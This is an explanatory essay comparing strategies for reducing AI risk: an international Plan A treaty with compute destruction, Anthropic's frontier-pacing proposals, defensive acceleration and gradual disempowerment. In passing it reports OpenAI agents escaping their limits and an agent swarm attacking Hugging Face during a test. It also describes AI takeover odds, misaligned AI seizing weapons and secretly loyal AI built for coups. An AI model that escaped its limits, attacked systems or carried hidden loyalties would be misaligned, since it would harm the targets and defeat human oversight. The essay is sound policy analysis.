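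The plan would bring many of the benefits that transhumanists want before superintelligence exists. Alexander expects a cure for cancer by 2035 and thinks people would probably conquer ageing by 2100. Carla, who halved the value of a good future because people would die waiting for it, would have much less reason to do so under Plan A. But these benefits are among the least certain parts of the scenario. The sympathetic review forecasts growth of 30 to 60 per cent a year, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo expects AI to spread through the economy more slowly than in the scenario.

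### Destroying computing power to deter cheating

The growth in computing power makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Kokotajlo estimates that the race could resume with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before. AI might then improve much faster than it would have without a deal. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this the problem of "dry tinder".

To deter governments from breaking the deal, the authors propose mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal failed, governments would destroy the data centres built since it began. Each side would put new data centres where the other could attack them. In the scenario, China builds many in Canada, within easy range of an American attack. A government considering breaking the deal would expect to lose most of the computing power it needed to win a race. Its rival would lose its new data centres too, so both would return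 to roughly their position in 2029. Hidden chips would survive, but the authors calculate that a secret project using the 1.5 per cent they expect inspectors to miss would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

This threat also affects whether a treaty is worth attempting. Ben, in the earlier example, wanted a 75 per cent chance that the treaty would hold before trying it, because he thought a failed treaty would leave the world much worse off than careful building. If destroying the new data centres fully restored the old position, a failed treaty would do no harm, and any treaty that would improve the outcome if it held would be worth trying, however likely it was to fail. If Davidson is right and the tinder remains, a failed treaty is worse than none, so a treaty is worth trying only if it is reasonably likely to hold.

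Plan A's threat resembles the one in an older proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which countries sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. According to *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, most critics of that proposal doubt the threat is credible, partly because an attack could provoke massive retaliation. Plan A makes the threat more credible by having governments agree to it beforehand and place the targets within reach. But a government that had just broken the agreement might still retaliate for the loss of its data centres.

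The sympathetic reviewer is less worried about a faster race, and expects researchers to learn more about alignment while the deal lasts, which would offset some of the added danger.

### What to do with less time

Plan A may need more political will than governments have. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) had already ranked the options, with less cooperation and less time for safety work in each lower one.

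| Plan | Who acts | Time gained | How to use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Governments cooperate internationally | About 10 years | Develop AI slowly and invest heavily in safety |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on the most urgent safety work |
| C | A leading company gives up its lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on alignment, then quickly hand the research to AI |
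| D | A small team works inside a company that keeps racing | Almost none | Get what safety research it can from AI with limited computing power |

Greenblatt estimated a 7 per cent risk of AI takeover under Plan A and a 75 per cent risk under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort and the priority is to create political will.

Plan B is the fallback if China refuses a deal. In *AI 2040*, the United States tries to sabotage foreign AI projects and uses the time gained. This plan needs no Chinese consent, but it risks retaliation and provides only a few years. The roadmap that the *Distillation* summarises suggests AI could help design missiles and drones to attack data centres, and warns that a misaligned AI might seize those weapons.

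The lost time also makes whole brain emulation, one route to a transhuman future, harder to achieve. The roadmap includes a very uncertain guess that emulation might take three to five years with powerful AI and up to trillions of dollars. That could fit within Plan A's decade, but would be very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C.

The best action depends on how much time a project has, because more time lets it refuse more risks. A project with years to spare can pause while its AI is still fairly easy to control. A company with a six-month lead has to choose at what point in development to use those months. Greenblatt and Larsen advise it to keep developing AI until its systems could take over safety research, because the same six months would then produce far more work. They accept that this increases the risk in the meantime, and say that takeover by misaligned AI is arguably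 the most likely result of Plan C, even with a responsible company in the lead.

The effect of publishing algorithms also depends on the plan. Under Plan A, it lets everyone check everyone else while the treaty limits how fast they can go. Under Plan C, it could let competitors catch up and end the pause that the leader's advantage was supposed to allow. Someone who recommends secrecy and someone who recommends openness may therefore agree about AI and disagree only about what governments will do.

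### The authors' odds

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if they do, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent, and he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Greenblatt's 7 per cent covers only AI takeover, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Combined with the chance of adoption, Kokotajlo's figure implies a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world follows Plan A and avoids catastrophe.

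They still prefer it because they think the alternatives are worse. Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent without Plan A and 15 per cent with it, and a campaign raises the chance of adoption from 10 to 12 per cent. Total risk would then fall by 0.02 × (0.50 − 0.15) = 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points. That is a large benefit if the whole future is at stake. Someone who thinks the present course is fairly safe would expect a much smaller benefit and might not think it worth pursuing.

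A plan can also be worth recommending without being the best use of everyone's effort. In 2025 Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D, which gives employees and leaders of AI companies a critical role. In July 2026 he still thought Plan A unlikely, but argued that even a poor version would help, because inspections and very open research would achieve a good deal without the rest of the plan. The paper also rejects a complete halt, Plan S, mainly on the expectation that it would be less stable.

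### Whether governments would agree

Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed for the good of humanity. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn also thought at first that too many unlikely things had to go right, but then decided that the problem was hard and this was the best plan available. Arithmetic supports his first reaction. If the plan depended on five independent steps, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, all five would succeed about 8 per cent of the time, which is within the range given in the plan.

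Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replies that any real future will include events that looked unlikely beforehand. In January 2020 few people expected long lockdowns or trillions of dollars in government payments, but a crisis made both possible within months. Politics can therefore change quickly, though a crisis could equally push governments towards a different policy. Tóth Csaba, a reader of the Plan A announcement, thinks that frightened politicians would take over the AI companies, and doubts that the companies could stay in private hands under a deal with China.

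Other critics in Mowshowitz's survey think China would reject any deal that kept it behind, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz agrees that there may be no terms both would accept. Kokotajlo now suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that China would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. This is consistent with Kokotajlo's argument, because China could catch up quickly by copying American work and then slow down when there was nothing left to copy. But if China kept improving at its own pace, the United States would have given up its lead for a delay of only about six months.

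Many critics reject the plan because they do not expect superintelligence soon. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asks what researchers could have learned by pausing in 2023 that would have made 2026's AI models safe, and notes that safety has improved alongside ability. Larsen answers that Plan A lets AI advance quickly to the level of top experts instead of pausing it now, and that this AI could then help with safety research.

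Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure which side is right about how AI will develop. He would join the critics if he were confident that AI would remain an ordinary technology, and would lean towards Plan A if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive in 2030. He suggests agreeing in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, that would make both sides more open to a slowdown. Sceptics could agree to this because they expect the signs never to appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, because people have already ignored many supposed red lines.

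### Power and judgement

The writer Ramez Naam calls Plan A a recipe for authoritarianism. He accepts that it is meant to prevent tyranny, but thinks its controls on computing and research violate at least the spirit of the American constitutional protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. He would prefer independent audits in a society that keeps power divided among governments and companies.

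Plan A also warns about concentrated power and predicts that a race would produce more of it. It argues that even if a company aligned its AI, a handful of people could briefly control the world's only superintelligences. Kokotajlo adds that a president cannot easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, but could use superintelligence to do so. The plan would spread capable AI among many companies and publish the research. Buterin, who worries about state power, sees a further advantage in mutual destruction, because a few governments could shut down advanced computing for everyone but could not easily shut it down only for people they disliked.

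This reply works only if the race is as dangerous as the authors think. If superintelligence is far away, Naam is comparing new government powers with a fairly normal world, and the powers look much worse. One commenter on Mowshowitz's survey also objects to making companies prove that their development is safe, because opponents of technology could demand ever more proof and turn a temporary pause into a permanent one. A permanent pause could itself be a catastrophe from a transhumanist point of view.

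The inspections are also limited by their reliance on human judgment, which better equipment cannot remove. Inspectors can count chips, but people have to decide whether an odd reading is an accounting error and whether a company's argument for the safety of a new model is sound. Open research lets outsiders challenge a bad decision, but officials can still ignore them. The proposal includes a scenario in which regulators approve flawed arguments for safety.

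The scenario also relies on lie detectors that work on both AI and people by the late 2030s. The sympathetic review gives about a 70 per cent chance that they will be reliable in time. Even a perfect lie detector would not catch an official who sincerely believed a bad argument.

### Whether the alignment work would succeed

Plan A ends with building superintelligence, which MIRI wants to ban. Soares calls the plan the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but doubts that it would work as written. He expects that people and AI working together would settle on wrong answers about alignment. He thinks the correct answer is probably that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people who had spent years preparing to build it would be unlikely to accept this.

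In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the plan's authors agreed that it might be very difficult to make AI wise enough about philosophical questions to deserve the handover, and wished the team had thought about the problem more carefully. Ngo and Mowshowitz would both prefer a slower handover.

Plan A allows governments to extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Soares thinks evidence from the attempt could persuade leaders to switch to a complete halt, so he does not regard trying Plan A as fatal. But the plan's designers chose a pace of one or two decades because they doubt a deal would survive much longer. If alignment took 30 years, governments would have to keep extending a treaty that its designers expected to weaken, while hidden projects had more time to succeed.

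## Build at the frontier and slow down from there

Plan A requires governments to agree to something they may well refuse. Another strategy can start without them. Careful developers build the most capable AI, then use their position to make the rest of the industry safer and slower. The best-known advocate of this strategy is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Lawfare, he left OpenAI because he feared that it did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough. Anthropic and OpenAI are both frontier companies, meaning they build the most capable AI models of their time.

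Amodei described the future he wants in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He suggested AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years and might double the human lifespan to about 150 years. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he summed up this future as a civilisation that has dealt with the risks of AI and uses it to raise everyone's quality of life. Like Goertzel and Carla, he is also moved by the harm that delay can cause. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

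### The case for being in front

Anthropic describes its work as a calculated bet. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, it argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", safety-focused companies should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others. Anthropic is comparing building AI with a world in which someone less careful builds it, whereas MIRI compares it with one in which governments have stopped everyone.

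Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the size of the danger depends largely on how developers train a model, whether they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

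A company at the frontier can also study the systems that matter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. But researchers could do much of that work without training anything stronger, so this argument supports a pause today about as well as it supports staying at the frontier.

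Another reason is influence over other companies, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". For example, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give its rivals a false impression.

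Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a stronger claim from September 2026, that "you can't do safety from second place". But Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing all of its influence.

Commercial success also gets lawmakers to listen to a company. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes political institutions as very slow to act. Anthropic published a framework for legislation at about the same time, in June 2026. According to The Decoder, it would require frontier companies to issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator, and it would let the government block risky models. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's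 Strategy*, is highly critical of the company but accepts that commercial success helps it influence policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Finally, Amodei says that authoritarian states such as China must not build powerful AI first. He thinks that if a democratic country stops alone, it only changes who takes the risk and who holds power afterwards.

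### Pressure from inside the companies

Employees asked for the means to slow down before their chief executives did. In July 2026, more than 1,000 people who worked at frontier companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes their central request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Reece (2026) quotes their statement that society may need "the option to buy time". The signatories left open when to slow down, and Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes a long argument afterwards about when that would be prudent.

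Jacob Coxon went further and called for a pause when he resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that he left because he thought both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. He also said that people building these systems sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

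Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, answered that Coxon was right, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), and gave the danger a chance of more than one in ten over the next decade. They agree that the danger is large, but Coxon concluded that he should leave and ask for a pause, while Hubinger still works at Anthropic.

Amodei answered the employees' letter by adopting its phrase. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, days after Coxon resigned.

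### The September plan

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability without stopping development. Amodei gave two reasons for it. Since the summer AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

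1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), evaluators would work in Anthropic's offices with a badge, a company laptop and roughly the permissions of its internal risk teams. They could publish their findings without the company's editorial control, though Anthropic could redact passages that were sensitive for security, legal or business reasons. Amodei compares this to banking, where regulators sometimes place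 supervisors among the staff. Without evaluators inside a company, its rivals can't tell whether it has slowed down as promised.

Amodei also argues in the essay that America should slow down only as much as its lead over China allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake American ones. He therefore wants to protect that lead by banning sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and by acting against smuggling and the unauthorised copying of American models' abilities.

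Anthropic's own lead over its American rivals may be much shorter. CA23 expects that Anthropic will be able to give up less than a month by the time it matters, whereas Greenblatt's Plan C assumed that a leading company could give up two to nine months. The second step is so important to the plan because each American company could take more time without falling behind the others if they all slowed together.

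### Five principles for a law

Part 2, which Amodei published on 30 November, turns pacing into an outline for American legislation.

Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Assessing a model before release matters because it can do damage, or help build a stronger model, before any customer sees it. Mowshowitz supports the rule but thinks companies could easily game it. He says Anthropic has already written one safety document to satisfy a California law and kept another as its real policy.

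Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test and audit the models. The government could then block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The third principle would require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators.

The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, ranging from mundane jobs that companies have given AI for years, such as writing code to filter data, to a process that runs entirely without human involvement or understanding. He wants to prevent the latter without banning the former. He proposes that a significantly more capable model be barred from helping to improve future frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days, and that an agency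 be able to extend this period substantially. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) notes that human researchers would use the time to examine the new model.

Finally, regulators could stop the training or deployment of any model that reached a given level of ability without safety and security to match.

Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He would also leave companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed every rule. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points.

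### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they can't.

Only the first reason depends on who else pauses. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to answer Scott Alexander's question of whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant party. If he would, his dispute with the supporters of Plan A and Plan S is mostly about whether China would agree and whether anyone could verify compliance. If he would still refuse, they disagree about how hard alignment is or how harmful delay is, and even a reliable treaty with China would not resolve that disagreement. Part 2 does not settle which is the case. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We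 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's answer, that reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and so probably a deal with China.

The promise to stop also depends on Anthropic recognizing when it should stop. In an early statement of its views, the company said that if safe advanced AI turned out to be impossible, it would gather the evidence and sound the alarm. It also warned that the signs might appear suddenly and be hard to spot.

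The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop. After the first essay, he took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h. After the second, he revised that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The analogy fits the danger of misalignment well, but it leaves out other AI developers, who are the subject of Amodei's first objection to stopping.

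Other chief executives have endorsed the direction more readily than the details. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that "the direction is correct" but the details needed work. OpenAI has since shown more interest in stopping development than Amodei has. Its representatives told reporters that they had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes Amodei's legislative proposal as more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI.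 It also quotes Representative Greg Casar, who considers the proposal inadequate and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence outright.

### What the companies have done

OpenAI stopped some training twice in 2026, both times after its agents had escaped their limits. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests in August and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

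Anthropic then moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei says the delay did not follow an accident. The company wanted time to improve its models' alignment and protect them better against theft, and it will wait longer if the work is not good enough by January. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, while small-scale research continues. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

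Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. During that time, it may use a new model for safety and security research but not to make future models more capable. The AI Futures Project estimates that even the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

### Whether joining the race speeds it up

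Amodei concedes the oldest objection to his strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. CA23 thinks Anthropic's behaviour contradicts this. On this reading, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and plans to use its lead to work on alignment before gambling on one decisive act to make the world safe.

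The earlier example of Ann and Ben shows when the trade is worth making. Suppose that, if no treaty holds, Anthropic's entry raises the chance that a careful company is in front from 20 to 50 per cent. Ben gives careful building a 0.8 chance of a good future and a rushed race 0.5, so entry raises his estimate of a good future without a treaty from 0.56 to 0.65. Ann's figures are 0.3 and 0.1, so her estimate rises from 0.14 to 0.20. But a faster race also leaves less time to negotiate a treaty, and Ann had given a treaty an even chance of holding. If entry lowered that chance by more than about 4 percentage points, she would think it did more harm than good. Ben gave a treaty only a 10 per cent chance, and would favour entry even if it made a treaty impossible.

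So someone can accept everything Amodei says about careful developers and still think Anthropic has done harm, if they think a treaty was possible. Mowshowitz objects instead that even the "top" of this race is woefully inadequate, so making other companies match it does little to make up for going faster.

### Money and judgement

In the blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026), someone who missed the chance to sign the employees' letter worries that the two leading companies have to beat each other and justify their valuations. Both have sought money from the stock market, and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Part 2 appeared. The Associated Press's September report quotes Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, who thinks talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as military uses of AI. Anthropic replied that it had called for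 regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its training pause.

The record on incentives is mixed. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of its several-month lead as a result. In the same month, a draft bill leaked from the company. Mowshowitz did not think it was clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law, which Part 2 opposes.

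The pretraining delay is harder to judge. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. Tech Trenches still believes the delay is real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow it down relative to its competitors. If that is true, each further delay will set shareholders' interests against the reason for it.

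### Promises that companies can change

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode lists the change among criticisms to which Amodei has responded. The new condition follows from the argument for building at the frontier, because a company that believes less careful rivals would overtake it has a reason not to stop. It also makes the commitment to pause weakest in a close race, when companies are most likely to skimp on safety.

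A company can revise such a policy in good faith. Karnofsky (2024) had argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies should treat their safety commitments like early versions of a product, releasing them quickly and improving them as they learn, because waiting for mature methods could take decades. He later joined Anthropic. His argument is a good defence of changing a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing, but a weaker defence of removing an obligation to stop, since other people may have relied on that obligation when they decided to trust the company.

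Embedded evaluators are supposed to make companies' promises easier to check. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, began this work at Anthropic in October, and in November it published a finding that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Outsiders could hardly have learned this any other way. But Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given evaluators the same full access as employees, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators also can't force a company to keep a promise, though they can report that it was broken.

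Amodei agrees that no one should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, so he wants a law. President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" that helps China, and sees no need for new regulation. Until Congress acts, Anthropic alone decides whether to change the length of its 14-day period and when its next model is safe enough to train.

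## Spread power and build defences

Anthropic's strategy would leave the most capable AI with a handful of companies. Some people who want the same transhuman future think this is the main danger. They worry more about a few people controlling very capable AI, or about a society that gradually stops needing humans, than about one rogue system. They would rather spread AI widely, along with defences against it.

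Some executives objected on these grounds as soon as Amodei published his pacing essay in September 2026. The Indian Express reported that Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere called the leading companies' proposed coordination "a cartel by any other name". Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported outside auditors but said that a handful of entities must not control AI. Gomez is not a neutral critic, since he competes with the companies that would be coordinating. But the worry is older than the essay, and others have developed it in more detail.

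### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, proposed one such approach in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it d/acc, or defensive acceleration, and the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. He argued that people should speed up technology, but favour the kinds that make defending easier than attacking and do not give more power to a central authority.

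Buterin argues that freedom depends on easy defence. Mountains helped the Swiss to govern themselves without a strong ruler. Where attacking is easy, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe until someone offers to protect them and then stays in charge for good. Defences should therefore come early, before fear makes central control look like the only option. He divides them into four areas:

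- **Physical.** Communities need power, food and communications that keep working when supply chains fail. Buterin expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.
- **Biological.** Clean indoor air, early detection and vaccines that any modern clinic could make would stop many epidemics without compulsion.
- **Cyber.** Secure chips, hardened operating systems and cryptography protect people whoever the attacker is.
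- **Information.** Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, displays the notes that users from opposing political camps both find helpful.

The critics Buterin found most persuasive said there was no time for all this. If superintelligence is only a few years away, governments also have to slow the dangerous work. In *d/acc* (2025), he answered with two stopgaps. One is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. Owners would then have a reason to secure their equipment.

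The other stopgap is a switch that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a new permission each week. Each permission would cover every chip, so no government could exempt its army. Buterin wants to include militaries because he thinks they are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and safety laws usually exempt them.

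The switch would be a form of central control, since any one of the three bodies could shut down most advanced computing by refusing to sign. Buterin prefers it to limits that one country imposes on others. He regards both measures as temporary, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

*Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026) reports that Buterin has since come to consider slowing AI hopeless. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, he also opposes a plan for safety-minded companies to take the lead and then push for a worldwide halt, because it could make those companies distrust one another. He prefers stronger defences and broader access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

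### How people could lose influence without an attack

Better defences help against an attacker, but people could also lose control through a series of ordinary decisions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. AI could remove that need in five steps:

1. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because someone needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for labour about 60 per cent.
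2. AI learns to do the work better and more cheaply. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. Less money goes to workers, so their wishes have less effect on what companies make.
3. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits, and on AI police, soldiers and officials. They lose much of their reason to educate citizens or listen to them, and no longer need people who might refuse an order.
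4. Culture changes too. A destructive ideology has always needed living followers, which limited the harm it could do before it died out. AI systems that create and spread ideas among themselves would remove this limit.
5. A remedy in one area creates dependence in another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they depend on the state while the state no longer depends on them.

People as a whole can lose influence even if every AI system always does what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but no longer decide where their civilisation is going, and a worse one, in which they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues count even the milder outcome as an enormous loss of human potential, whereas Cappelen and colleagues would count it as survival if people kept enough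 private freedom.

The mechanism also raises a problem for Plan A, which would pay people a dividend when hardly anyone has a job. The dividend would keep them comfortable, but it would also make them depend on the state in the way the fifth step describes.

The best historical evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that these governments need their citizens' taxes less and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Norway is one exception. It earned a great deal from oil and stayed democratic, but it was already a democracy when it found oil and still taxes its people. This suggests that institutions people have already built can survive when the state comes to need those people less. But every oil state has still needed human soldiers and officials, so none is a full test of the mechanism.

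*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did essential work, they would keep some bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the danger through measures such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

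### Coups with AI

A small group could also take this power deliberately. Dictators still need soldiers and officials who will obey them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI more capable than people would remove this need, even in established democracies. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that systems sold to an army would one day obey someone else. A few officials could keep for themselves AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. In its summary, Forethought, the research group that published the report, considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officers the most likely plotters.

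One proposal is that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several outside parties, while governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures would spread power without releasing the models' weights. A company can withdraw shared access if something goes wrong, but it can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

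A coup could also let a misaligned AI take power for itself. One reader of the report argued that plotters would have to trust their AI with enormous power and would have few people left to watch it.

### Why more alignment could mean more danger

An AI is of little use in a coup unless it does what its owner wants, so better alignment might help the plotters. The computer scientist Stephen Casper developed this idea in a 2025 essay that describes AI safety as a "neverending" institutional challenge. He argues that alignment is enough for safety only if the owners are reliably responsible and no disaster arises from the system as a whole. Nuclear weapons are aligned in the sense that they reliably destroy cities when their owners want them to, so the remaining danger lies in institutions. He adds that progress on alignment can speed up AI development and make deliberate misuse more harmful.

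Casper told the podcaster Liron Shapira in 2026 that he supports a pause and would also like to halt research on aligning superintelligence with its creators' goals. He puts the chance of doom at 5 to 10 per cent, and thinks a gradual loss of human influence is more likely than a sudden takeover. In his 2025 essay, he recommends stronger government oversight, more transparency from companies and better preparation for disasters.

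The same research could look protective to one person and dangerous to another if they disagree about how likely misaligned AI is to cause catastrophe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that aligned superintelligence controlled by a few people leads to catastrophe 20 per cent of the time, and that researchers can raise the chance of alignment from 50 to 80 per cent. If a misaligned system causes catastrophe 95 per cent of the time, roughly as MIRI believes, this research cuts the total risk from 57.5 to 35 per cent. If existing institutions would contain most misaligned systems, so that only 10 per cent cause catastrophe, the research raises the total risk from 15 to 18 per cent, because aligned systems are then more likely to cause catastrophe than misaligned ones.

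Most people who fear superintelligence would reject that condition. In the comments on Casper's essay, an alignment researcher compared his position to opposing high-security laboratories because some virologists ignore the rules. Safety requires both good methods and people who use them. Casper replied that he was glad such methods exist, but that the leading companies give alignment far more attention than its usefulness deserves. He also thinks existing methods are more likely than not to be good enough already, and his argument depends heavily on this view of how hard alignment is.

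Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, also warns that much alignment work brings dangerous capabilities closer, but his reason counts against spreading AI too. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence gives people, including by making dangerous technologies easier to develop, so an obedient system would still worry him if a million people had it.

### Open AI and merging with machines

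Goertzel, who wanted to build advanced AI early and study it, also wants no single company or government to own it. He founded SingularityNET, a blockchain-based network where developers can offer AI services without a central owner.

Buterin shares that aim but doubts that many competing superintelligences would stay in balance. He has seen how much effort decentralisation takes within Ethereum, where one program ran more than 70 per cent of the network until a deliberate campaign brought its share below 45 per cent. The strongest superintelligence might improve itself and pull ahead before anyone could respond. Even if the balance held, he thinks people would end up as the machines' pets. He compares a person who commands a superintelligence to an eight-year-old who legally owns a clever adult and would soon sign a paper setting that adult free.

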